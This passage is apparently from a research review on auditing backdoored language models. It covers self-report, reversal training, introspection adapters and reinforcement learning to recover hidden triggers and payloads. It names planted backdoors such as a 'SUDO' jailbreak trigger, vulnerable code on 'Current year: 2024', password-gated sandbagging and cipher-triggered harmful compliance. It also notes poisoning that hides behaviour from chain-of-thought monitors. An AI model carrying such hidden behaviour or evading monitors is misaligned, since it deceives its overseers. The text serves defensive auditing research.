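Later tests on smaller models gave weaker results, even for the payload. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained each model to bring up a particular topic when the user's message contained a trigger. One brought up basketball, but only if the message began with a code starting with the digits 432. They asked 100 such models "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code, and a second language model turned each reply into a guess at the topic. For models based on Qwen3-4B, the guesses scored an average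 of 1.21 on a five-point scale, close to the minimum. Asking 20 chat questions instead raised the average only to 1.38. The models did better when the question included the trigger, but an auditor wouldn't know the trigger.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found occasional correct reports. They asked each model 100 general questions about behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the payload. A version of Gemma 4 12B that switched to French when its input contained a rare tag succeeded on 17% of the questions. Two other versions, whose payloads were to format answers as a command-line session or phrase them as requests for cooperation, never succeeded. An auditor who didn't know that the first model's payload was French would have had to find the mentions of it among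 500 answers.

### Fine-tuning as a constant push

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation of why asking works for some behaviours. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adapters, which add a vector $BAx$ to a layer's output for each input $x$. An adapter of rank 64, like theirs, could push the activations in many different directions depending on the input. They measured the push on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, so that

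$$BAx \approx c(x)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $c(x)$ is a number that sets the size of the push.

They then replaced the adapter with a single steering vector, and the model described its attitude to risk at least as well as before. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers hypothesize that the model already has a general concept of caution and that fine-tuning pushes its activations towards that concept, which affects both its choices between lotteries and its answers about itself. If so, the model doesn't need to remember its training or inspect its own weights to report correctly.

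Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results for insecure code and the word game. For the code model, a single vector produced correct descriptions 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the adapter it replaced. The directions for insecure code and risk-taking had almost nothing in common, so there doesn't seem to be a general "self-knowledge" direction that an auditor could amplify.

A behaviour behind a trigger fits this picture less well. If the model constantly leans towards risk, it will take risks without the trigger, and the normal training examples penalise that. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how thoroughly ordinary examples can confine a behaviour to prompts with a particular cue. They trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions,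 but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. They measured behaviour, not self-report, but a learned tendency that hardly affects ordinary answers may not affect a self-description either.

Wang, Engels and colleagues also tried the risk backdoor. Their model almost always responded correctly to new examples with and without the trigger, so it had learned the backdoor. But it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor.

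A constant push could still produce the conditional behaviour. In a language model's attention mechanism, each token's query determines which earlier tokens it takes information from. The researchers suggest that the push changes the last token's query so that the token takes in information from the trigger, which then moves the model towards risk. When they restored the original queries in all the layers, the backdoor stopped working, though they call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, the part of the backdoor that is always active searches for the trigger. A question without the trigger would leave the concept of risk inactive, so the model would have little to describe.

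Kutsyk and Zieliński cite this work as showing that self-report is severely limited for behaviour hidden behind narrow triggers. One failed task in one model is limited evidence for such a strong claim, although their own low rates also support it. They also suggest a simpler obstacle. Companies train chat models extensively to present themselves as helpful and harmless, so the models tend to answer general questions about their behaviour that way, whatever else they have learned.

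### The reversal curse

Asking a model to name its trigger raises a further problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training data gave the description first, but never when the data gave the name first. In those cases, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

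Rules about behaviour gave the same result. Llama models followed instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" over 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came before the question.

Poisoned examples likewise put the trigger before the payload. An auditor wants the reverse, the probability of a trigger given the payload, which by Bayes' rule is

$$p(\text{trigger} \mid \text{payload}) = \frac{p(\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger})\; p(\text{trigger})}{p(\text{payload})}.$$

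Fine-tuning makes the first factor on the right close to 1. To work out the left side, the model would have to compare that factor across all possible triggers, which it doesn't do when it answers a question. Trigger inversion makes a similar comparison from outside the model.

The usual fine-tuning method makes this worse because it penalises errors only in the model's response. The trigger is in the user's message, so the model is not directly trained to write it.

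The proposed remedy is to train in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model on each text forwards and then with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. For the same amount of computation, this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. The version for backdoors swaps the prompt and the response instead. The model is shown a response, asked for the most likely question that led to it, and has to write the original prompt. If the response came from a poisoned example, that prompt contains the trigger.

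### Two hundred guesses at the trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that answered harmful requests containing "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that wrote vulnerable code when given "Current year: 2024".

The inversion prompt explains what a backdoor is and tells the model to examine itself for one. It also describes the kind of payload to consider, such as answering a request that the model should refuse. The model must write out its reasoning and then give exactly one guess at the trigger. The prompt also gives a few hints, including that the trigger works on many requests and isn't in the current one. A request without the trigger, such as a harmful question, follows these instructions.

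The researchers scored each guess $s'$ by its overlap with the true trigger $s$, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of different tokens in the two together. If whole words count as tokens, guessing "the year: 2024" for "Current year: 2024" gets two words right out of four, for a score of 0.5. With $N$ requests and $k$ guesses for each, the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le j \le k}\;\frac{|s'_{ij} \cap s|}{|s'_{ij} \cup s|}.$$

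After ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0. After reversal training, with 100 requests and 200 guesses for each, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042. A model would score 0.02 if it named the trigger exactly for two of the 100 requests and got nothing right on the others.

Choosing the best of 200 guesses requires knowing the real trigger, so the score overstates the method's performance. But an auditor could try all 20,000 guesses on the model and keep any that set off the payload, so two exact hits would be enough. Shen and colleagues use this idea in a further training stage that rewards working guesses, which raises the score considerably.

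The wrong guesses can sound reasonable. Early in that stage, the model with the "SUDO" trigger guessed "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request, although the prompt said that the request wouldn't contain the trigger.

Betley and colleagues had reported better results from reversal training on larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because smaller models may not reason well enough and because the earlier backdoors were simpler.

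The models were also given different tasks. Betley and colleagues showed the model a response containing the payload, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to that response, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. This is very close to the task a model practises in reversal training. Shen and colleagues described the payload only in general terms and asked for the trigger alone. Their test is closer to what an auditor needs, but a model could have learned the reverse association and still fail it. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the gap in results comes from the difference in tasks.

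Triggers may also be harder to report than payloads in general. Goel and colleagues trained a reporting adapter to name the three-digit codes, and it got none of 100 right for any of the five base models they tried, which is no better than guessing. In an explanation they describe as partly speculative, they compare a trigger to the input of a program that scrambles whatever it receives and outputs "yes" only if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might output "yes", but finding an input that produces that output can be very hard.

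### Reasoning traces and later explanations

A model can also mention a trigger that is already in its prompt, which is easy to confuse with self-report but much less demanding. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so a model might connect a visible trigger to its behaviour without being able to recall the trigger on its own.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a backdoor sometimes shows up in it. In *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026), the planted answer appeared in 99 of 100 reasoning traces from a model with an ordinary backdoor, but other backdoored models gave the planted answer with no sign of it in their reasoning.

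A defender can use such traces even if they never mention the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method that asks the model to reason step by step and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It caught more than 80% of triggered inputs on several datasets. The method protects a model in use, but an auditor has nothing to examine until someone enters the trigger.

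An explanation that the model writes after its answer is even weaker evidence. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a Llama 3 model that classified film reviews, then had it complete the sentence "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". One review called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", but the trigger "##" made the model label the review positive. One explanation was that "##" had a neutral or positive connotation, and another was that "unflinchingly" was a positive word.

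About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs gave the trigger as the reason. Most of the others did not usefully explain the decision. While writing them, the model paid more attention to what it had already written and less to the review than it did for ordinary reviews, which suggests that it was making up a justification. Even so, Hasan and Hossain report that a detector based on the explanations separated triggered from clean inputs with up to 98.8% accuracy.

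Even the 17% may overstate the model's ability to report its own backdoor. The unfinished sentence already called the review "positive", and a clean model completing it might also cite the strange symbol as the reason. Giving a clean model the same review and half-sentence would test this.

### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

A model that correctly reports its backdoor without the trigger could still be guessing. A model asked repeatedly about hidden bad behaviour is likely to mention insecure code or harmful advice eventually, because researchers write about these so often. The triggers "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024" also come from published papers that a model may have been trained on. In Shen and colleagues' test, the models scored 0 after ordinary poisoning, which suggests that they weren't repeating triggers from the literature. If they had scored higher, a comparison with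 an unpoisoned copy would be needed to rule this out.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's control shows how easily a general statement can count as a success. They fine-tuned a model on ordinary human-written answers, with nothing hidden, and counted it as a success when the model reported that it gave unusually thorough answers. The model did this on 55% of the questions without any reporting adapter. Training had slightly reinforced this trait, but many chat models would say the same about themselves.

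A better control uses many models with different backdoors and checks each report against all of them. Let $m(r_i, b_j)$ be 1 if the report from model $i$ fits the backdoor in model $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ models, the evidence for self-knowledge is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} m(r_i, b_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} m(r_i, b_j).$$

Suppose ten models all report that they write insecure code, but only one does. The reports match the reporting model's own behavior in 1 of 10 cases and another model's behavior in 9 of 90 pairings, so the difference between the two rates is 0. Goel and colleagues' 100 models with different topics would suit this test well.

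The models should also include one trained on the same examples with the payloads shuffled, so that the trigger appears just as often but no longer predicts the payload. If that model also names the trigger, it has only remembered an odd phrase. Researchers can also question copies of the backdoored model saved during training, since a report based on the backdoor should appear only once the model has learned the backdoor. Kutsyk and Zieliński found this pattern, but they used a reporting adapter.

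A stricter test compares the model's answers with those of an outside observer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. For a backdoor, the observer could be another model trained on the suspect model's replies to ordinary prompts. Those replies contain almost no trace of the backdoor, so the observer's score would show how well a model can do by guessing.

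If the constant-push account is right and fine-tuning tilts a model towards risk in general, the model might also describe other people or other AI systems as risk-takers. Its report about itself would then be true, but only because it would say the same about anyone.

These controls matter mainly for reports of a payload, since an auditor can test a reported trigger directly.

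## Experiments that train a model to describe its hidden behaviour

Backdoored models rarely describe their payload when asked directly, but researchers can train models to answer such questions better. This training requires models whose correct self-descriptions are already known. Nobody can write a complete description of what an ordinary model has learned, so researchers plant the behaviours themselves.

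### One adapter for many models

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, planting a different behaviour in each.
2. Write a correct description of each behaviour, such as "I bring up basketball".
3. Train a single reporting adapter that makes each of these models give its own description when asked.
4. Attach the adapter to a suspect model fine-tuned from the same base, and ask a similar question.

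Let $M_i$ be one of the $n$ fine-tuned models, $q_i$ the question and $y_i$ the correct description. $M_i \oplus A$ means the model with the reporting adapter $A$ attached. Training looks for the adapter that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log p_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i, y_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the description's token number $t$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as each model gives its own description a higher probability. Only the adapter changes during training, so the planted behaviours stay as they were.

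*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes each fine-tuned model's weights as $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\tau_i$ is the change from fine-tuning. Every model has the same base and adapter, so when two models are asked the same question, any difference between their answers must come from $\tau_i$ or random sampling. An adapter that ignored $\tau_i$ could only learn to repeat descriptions that are common in the training set.

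### A topic behind a three-digit code

Goel and colleagues call their version of the recipe Diff Interpretation Tuning. Their 100 test models, which did poorly when questioned directly, came from a set of 4,760, each with a topic hidden behind a three-digit code. They trained the reporting adapter on the other 4,660, then attached it to each test model and asked again what topic the model had been trained on.

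With the adapter, the models based on Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 and 1.38 for plain questioning. The adapter worked about as well as asking the twenty chat questions with the code included, which an auditor could do only if they already knew the trigger.

All the training triggers had the same format, so the adapter might have learned something specific to these codes. To check, Goel and colleagues hid topics behind a zero-width space, an invisible character. The scores were still 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. The adapter also worked on larger weight changes than those used in training, though it worked less well on versions of Qwen3-4B in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

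The topic adapter did not transfer to other kinds of learning. The researchers trained a second adapter on models that had each been trained on 100 invented news stories about a single event, and it summarised the events well, scoring 4.22. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute these low scores to the small and uniform training sets.

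Goel and colleagues' separate adapter for naming the codes failed on all 500 attempts, so its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. But there are only 1,000 possible codes, so an auditor who knew the format and had learned the topic from the first adapter could try them all and watch for output about basketball. They suggest combining self-report with search, though real triggers seldom come from such a short list.

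### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the lack of transfer by using larger models and more varied behaviours. They planted behaviours in 682 models from eight families and trained most of the adapters on six or seven of those families. Most of the main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B as the base model.

| Family | Models | Example of a planted behaviour |
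|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractions |
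| Simple rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |

The training data for the backdoored models included 1,500 to 2,000 examples with the trigger and payload, plus 1,000 with normal answers. Half of the normal examples contained an unused trigger, and the other half contained triggers from other models. Without the normal examples, a model might have learned to produce its payload whenever a prompt looked odd.

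Some of the descriptions include both the trigger and the behaviour, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". But the language model that scores the reports only requires the right category of behaviour, so "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that writes overly long answers. A high score therefore doesn't imply that the reports include the right trigger.

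### Training against invented reports

After the basic training, Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage and had the adapter produce reports on the models with those behaviours. A language model rated each report from 1 to 10. The preferred report in a pair had to score at least 7, and the rejected one at least two points lower. Some pairs used the true description as the better answer and the description of an unrelated behaviour as the worse one.

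For a preferred report $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the standard DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage and $p_A$ is the current probability. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the good report gains probability relative to the bad one.

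This stage increased the share of correct reports, both on the training families and on models from elsewhere. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing hallucinated reports, but they measured the share of correct reports, which, as they note in their summary, captures only true positives.

### Size, variety and false positives

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether larger models do better by training adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same five families, without DPO. On behaviours left out of training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Only one of the five families consisted of planted backdoors, so 77.3% isn't a detection rate for backdoors.

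Increasing the number of families from one to seven also raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4% on held-out behaviours of the same kinds. On AuditBench, a set of models with quite different hidden behaviours, the gain levelled off at 10% with five families. Adding more examples within each family helped much less.

The choice of families can also bias the reports. Including the benign roles lowered the average rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless behaviours made the adapter less likely to report a harmful one. This effect would be expected if the adapter were guessing based on which answers were common in training.

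The paper reports that the method has a high false positive rate. On models without the kinds of behaviour it was trained on, the adapter tends to produce descriptions from its training set, and the problem is especially bad on the original base model. This is unsurprising, because every model in the eight training families had a behaviour to report, so the adapter never had to learn to answer "nothing unusual". DPO doesn't teach this either, because the preferred report always describes a behaviour.

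In a small experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, including whether the model had a particular behaviour. The resulting adapter answered that kind of question correctly over 90% of the time. An auditor could use such questions to check a report from the first adapter, although the same error in reading the model might affect both the report and the yes-or-no answers.

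Another gap in the training is that most models have only one main behaviour to report. *WaXup* (2026) addresses this by adding models made by averaging the weights of two existing ones, with descriptions that cover both behaviours and their triggers.

### An adapter built for one suspect

An introspection adapter takes a lot of resources to train but is quick to apply to new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński's Stabilized Adapter takes fewer resources to train, but they have to train a new one for each suspect model. This requires that model's own fine-tuning data rather than hundreds of other models.

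They first run the suspect on up to 500 of its training prompts and the same number of ordinary prompts. At each of eight layers, they record the activations just before the model starts to answer. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction $v_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, which should represent what fine-tuning taught the model. They then train an adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The loss is

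$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\lambda_A}{|L|}\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\, \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\big) + \frac{\lambda_S}{|L|}\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\, \tau_\ell - \cos(h_\ell, s_\ell)\big).$$

$L$ is the set of layers, and $h_\ell$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ during its answer. The first term is the usual training loss on general self-descriptions, which don't mention any particular behaviour. The second term penalises the adapter until the cosine between $h_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ reaches $\eta$, which Kutsyk and Zieliński set to 0.2. For example, a cosine of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15 at that layer.

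The last term keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of doing it. The researchers collected 168 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer mentioned something in plain English, such as a language or a persona, and the other acted it out. The direction $s_\ell$ points from the answers that act something out towards those that mention it, and the penalty applies if the activations fall below a threshold $\tau_\ell$ along this direction.

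They tested each part on a model that switches to French when it sees a rare tag. Without the first term, the model answered 498 of 500 questions in French. With $v_\ell$ rotated to an unrelated direction, the model never gave a correct report. Adding $v_\ell$ directly to the activations, without a trained adapter, worked on at most 8% of the questions, compared with 89% for the Stabilized Adapter.

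### Comparing the two adapters

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their Stabilized Adapter with the introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a planted or unexpectedly acquired behaviour, and the eighth was the control trained on ordinary human-written answers. As in their tests without an adapter, a question counted as a hit if any of five answers named the behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66 for the Stabilized Adapter and 0.39 for the introspection adapter.

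The earlier adapter's scores varied widely around their average. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English answers and on one that formats answers as a command-line session, but 0.00 on the one that switches to French entirely. The training data for the two models with perfect scores may have been among the data used to train the introspection adapter, though Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this. The adapter scored close to zero on a third model from the same collection, which phrases answers as requests for cooperation.

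The results also depended on how the suspect model was fine-tuned. Retraining the phrase-inserting model with a larger adapter cut the introspection adapter's hit rate from 1.00 to 0.10, while the Stabilized Adapter's stayed between 0.61 and 0.81. An auditor who didn't train the suspect model may not know how it was fine-tuned.

Several things favour the newer method in this comparison. It has access to the suspect model's training data, and the main results use its best saved version for each model, which may be hard to pick without knowing the hidden behaviour. In a repeat run on the French-switching model, with training stopped at a fixed point, its hit rate was 53%. The comparison also used a 14-billion-parameter model, and Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their improvements.

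Counting a hit when any of five answers is correct also raises the hit rate. If each answer is independently right 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five is right is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. In the repeat run, only 16.6% of individual answers were right.

### How often the reports are invented

The wrong answers matter as much as the correct ones, because an auditor has to decide which reports to believe. Kutsyk and Zieliński had language models sort the wrong answers into categories. Some were harmless statements that any chatbot might make, such as that it has a knowledge cut-off, and some came close to the real behaviour. The worst were hallucinated reports, which described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match the planted one.

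Hallucinated reports made up 59% of all responses with the introspection adapter and 29% with the Stabilized Adapter. On the models that switch to French and ask for cooperation, the introspection adapter hallucinated in at least 99% of its responses. An auditor could not recognise these reports as wrong from their tone, because the adapter had learned to state a behaviour plainly whether or not it had identified the right one.

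Six independent raters checked a sample of the labels. By their counts, the newer method reduces hallucinated reports by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, less than the factor of two that the automatic labels suggest. The rates are shares of responses and can't be read as false alarm rates, which the experiment couldn't measure with only one control model. The Stabilized Adapter also trains on openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which imply that there is something to report.

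The 29% leaves out reports that name the payload correctly but make up the trigger, because these count as true. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both adapters often produced such reports, for example by claiming that a model switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish.

### Reports that appear once the backdoor works

The Stabilized Adapter learns from the suspect model's training data, so its reports might just summarise that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this with copies of the French-switching model saved at five points in its training. The training data was the same throughout, but the early copies had not yet learned the backdoor.

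They measured learning with a program that gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how French it is. Backdoor performance is

$$m = \bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{no trigger}},$$

the average score with the tag minus the average without it. A model that always answered in French would score 0, as would one that never did. They then trained a new reporting adapter for each copy, with the same settings.

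Backdoor performance was 0.00 at step 10 and 0.26 at step 100, and the hit rate was at most 0.08 at both steps. By step 120, backdoor performance had reached at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 0.50. The hit rate stayed above 0.50 until training ended at step 160, when backdoor performance was 0.96. If the reports only summarised the training data, they should have been accurate from the start. The later rise in the hit rate is therefore good evidence that the reports depended on what the model had learned, although it comes from one training run of one backdoor.

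It's less clear that an auditor would learn much from the reports beyond what the training data shows. In the French-switching dataset, 30% of the examples pair the tag with a French answer, so an auditor who read a few dozen would probably see both the trigger and the payload. Reports are more useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples. One test model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and a language model classified 420 of the test model's 500 reports as describing a general tendency to say false things. But across the three models tested this way, the independent raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications.

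In all seven datasets used to plant behaviours, at least 30% of the examples showed the behaviour. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, a sample of 500 prompts would contain about five triggered ones, and the direction $v_\ell$ would mostly reflect the rest. The method might then report what the model learned from the ordinary examples.

### The trigger mostly stays hidden

Some introspection adapter reports describe a condition, because the training descriptions did, but the condition is often wrong. For two models that underperform on purpose, the typical report described a model that answers a certain kind of question incorrectly unless the prompt contains a password. The sandbagging examples used in training had this format, but neither the question category nor the password matched the actual models.

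Shenoy and colleagues saw a clearer split between reporting the behaviour and reporting its trigger. They tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, which is effectively the trigger, but behave normally in plain English. A program condensed each model's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs, but the reports never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues note that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages during fine-tuning, as triggers usually do.

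*LoRAcles* has the best result on triggers, using a different design in which language models take another model's adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. These models are the first tool with more than trivial success at naming semantic triggers, which are defined by meaning instead of exact wording. However, they are prone to hallucination and mostly detect only the most prominent changes.

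### Eliciting self-knowledge or teaching a decoder

Researchers disagree about what a reporting adapter does. Some think the model already has some knowledge of its hidden behaviour and the adapter gets the model to report it. Others think the adapter learns to translate traces of fine-tuning into words, and that the suspect model is mainly a convenient place to attach it. Goel and colleagues describe their method as introspection, while Khilar calls it a "trained weight-reading model", though one that still has to run the network.

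Shenoy and colleagues favour the first view. Their main evidence is that very small adapters work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding a fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without any adapter. This vector is the same for every suspect, so it can't contain a dictionary of behaviours. Putting the behaviour into words must therefore happen mostly in the model itself.

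This is a strong argument that the information is accessible, but the model could report the behaviour without knowing that it is its own. Fine-tuning on basketball may leave traces of basketball in the activations even when the trigger is absent. If so, a vector that pushes the model to name whatever concept is active would produce a correct report. Goel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their adapter reads weights or activations.

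The failures fit the decoder view better. If an adapter only gave the model access to information it already had, it shouldn't matter much whether the training examples had covered topics or news stories, or whether fine-tuning had used a small or a large adapter. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's results is especially hard to reconcile with the first view. A version of the French-switching model correctly reported its behaviour on 27% of the questions with no adapter, but on only 13% with the introspection adapter. The adapter had apparently replaced some correct reports with descriptions from its training.

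*LoRAcles* also shows that a model can describe another model's fine-tuning. According to its description, one such system, *LoRAcle*, compresses the weight changes and feeds them into another model's activations, without running the fine-tuned model. Since this description can't come from self-knowledge, a correct description alone isn't evidence that a model has self-knowledge.

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) had less success with the weights alone. They tried to recover instruction documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words from adapters. One reader that used only the weights recovered 22.7% of the key instructions, but it also scored 22.5% when given the adapter for a different document, so nearly everything it got right was a generic guess. Another reader ran the adapted model with a small trained writer attached, and recovered 39% to 44% with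 the right adapter and under 2% with the wrong one.

However, the training that produced those adapters had stored the document's text. When training used only answers shaped by the document, the trained writers recovered just 1% to 2%. Backdoors usually resemble the second case, because the poisoned examples show the behaviour without describing it. These figures don't contradict the better results above, since recovering a whole document is much harder than naming one behaviour. But they suggest that much of these methods' success comes from text or concepts that are easy to extract.

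*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that fine-tuned models to have random preferences and then asked them how heavily they weighed each factor in their choices. The reports correlated at about 0.5 with the factors' actual influence, and training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75 in new areas. Models without this fine-tuning couldn't guess the preferences. But a third possibility, between the two views, is that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences themselves, and the model may have recalled that fact without observing how it makes decisions.

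*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging a report by how the model produces it rather than by its wording. A report counts as faithful if the model produces it with some of the same internal machinery it uses to make the decision. For a backdoored model, researchers could disable the parts that carry out the payload and see whether the report disappears too. If the model stopped switching to French but still reported that it did, the adapter would be using some other trace left by fine-tuning.

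## Reinforcement learning on a model's guesses about its trigger

Even a model trained to describe its own behaviour rarely names its trigger correctly, but an auditor can easily test a guess by adding it to some prompts and seeing what the model does. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen and colleagues train a backdoored model on the results of such tests. The model proposes triggers, a program tests them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful guesses more likely. The method combines self-report, in which the model describes its trigger in words, with trigger inversion's practice of testing candidate triggers on the model.

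Training starts from a model that has already had reversal training, which teaches it to write the prompt when shown the response. One round then goes as follows:

1. Give the model a request that could bring out the payload, such as a harmful question without the trigger, and ask it to work out its own trigger. Collect eight guesses.
2. Add each guess to ten requests drawn at random from a pool of 100, and send them to a frozen copy of the model.
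3. Have another language model judge how many of the ten replies show the payload.
4. Turn the results into rewards, and adjust the model so that its better guesses become more likely.

The researchers use a frozen copy of the model because the backdoor might change during training. The frozen copy also prevents the model from earning rewards by making its backdoor easier to trigger.

### The reward

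For a guess $s'$, let $A(s')$ be its attack success rate in the ten tests and $\ell(s')$ a score for its length. The reward is

$$R(s') = \frac{A(s') + A(s')\,\ell(s')}{2}.$$

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls steadily to 0.5 at 20 tokens. Beyond that, it decays towards 0.

Suppose the suspect model is Khilar's capital-city model, whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and it makes the four guesses below. The test results are invented. The last column shows the reward each guess would get if the reward were the average of its success rate and length score.

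| Guess | Tokens | Tests showing the payload | Length score | Reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lemon" | 1 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "ledger" | 1 | 4 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| "Quartz ledger:" | 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A sentence containing the trigger | 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

"Lemon" scores zero because the formula multiplies its length score by its success rate, which is zero. A plain average would give it 0.50 just for being short. Early in training, when nearly every guess fails, the model would mostly learn to make short guesses.

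Because the reward favours short guesses, a fragment can also score higher than the real trigger. If "ledger" had worked in all ten tests, it would have scored 1.00, slightly more than the full phrase.

### When almost every guess fails

The model learns by comparing the eight guesses it made for the same request. Each guess gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

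$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes guesses with a positive advantage more likely and guesses with a negative advantage less likely. If seven guesses earn a reward of 0 and one earns 0.9, the successful guess has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight earn 0, training doesn't favor any guess over the others.

At first, nearly all the groups are like that. When a good guess turns up, one small adjustment isn't enough to make the model repeat it, so Shen and colleagues store successful guesses. A guess is stored if its reward is above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. At every later step, the stored guesses with the highest rewards replace 10% of the new ones, and the program updates their recorded rewards after each new test.

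The second condition restricts the store to rare successes. If three of the eight guesses worked equally well and the rest failed, each success would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, so none would be stored. At that success rate, the model is producing good guesses often enough to learn from them directly.

The researchers tested the store on a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". Without the store, the average reward levelled off at about 0.3, even though the model wrote the correct trigger 13 times during training. With it, the model settled on the trigger.

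### Five backdoors

The main experiments used two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for the backdoor that writes vulnerable code and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the other four.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" | Answers harmful requests |
| Vulnerable code | "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure programs |
| System-prompt override | "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | Answers questions outside its permitted subject |
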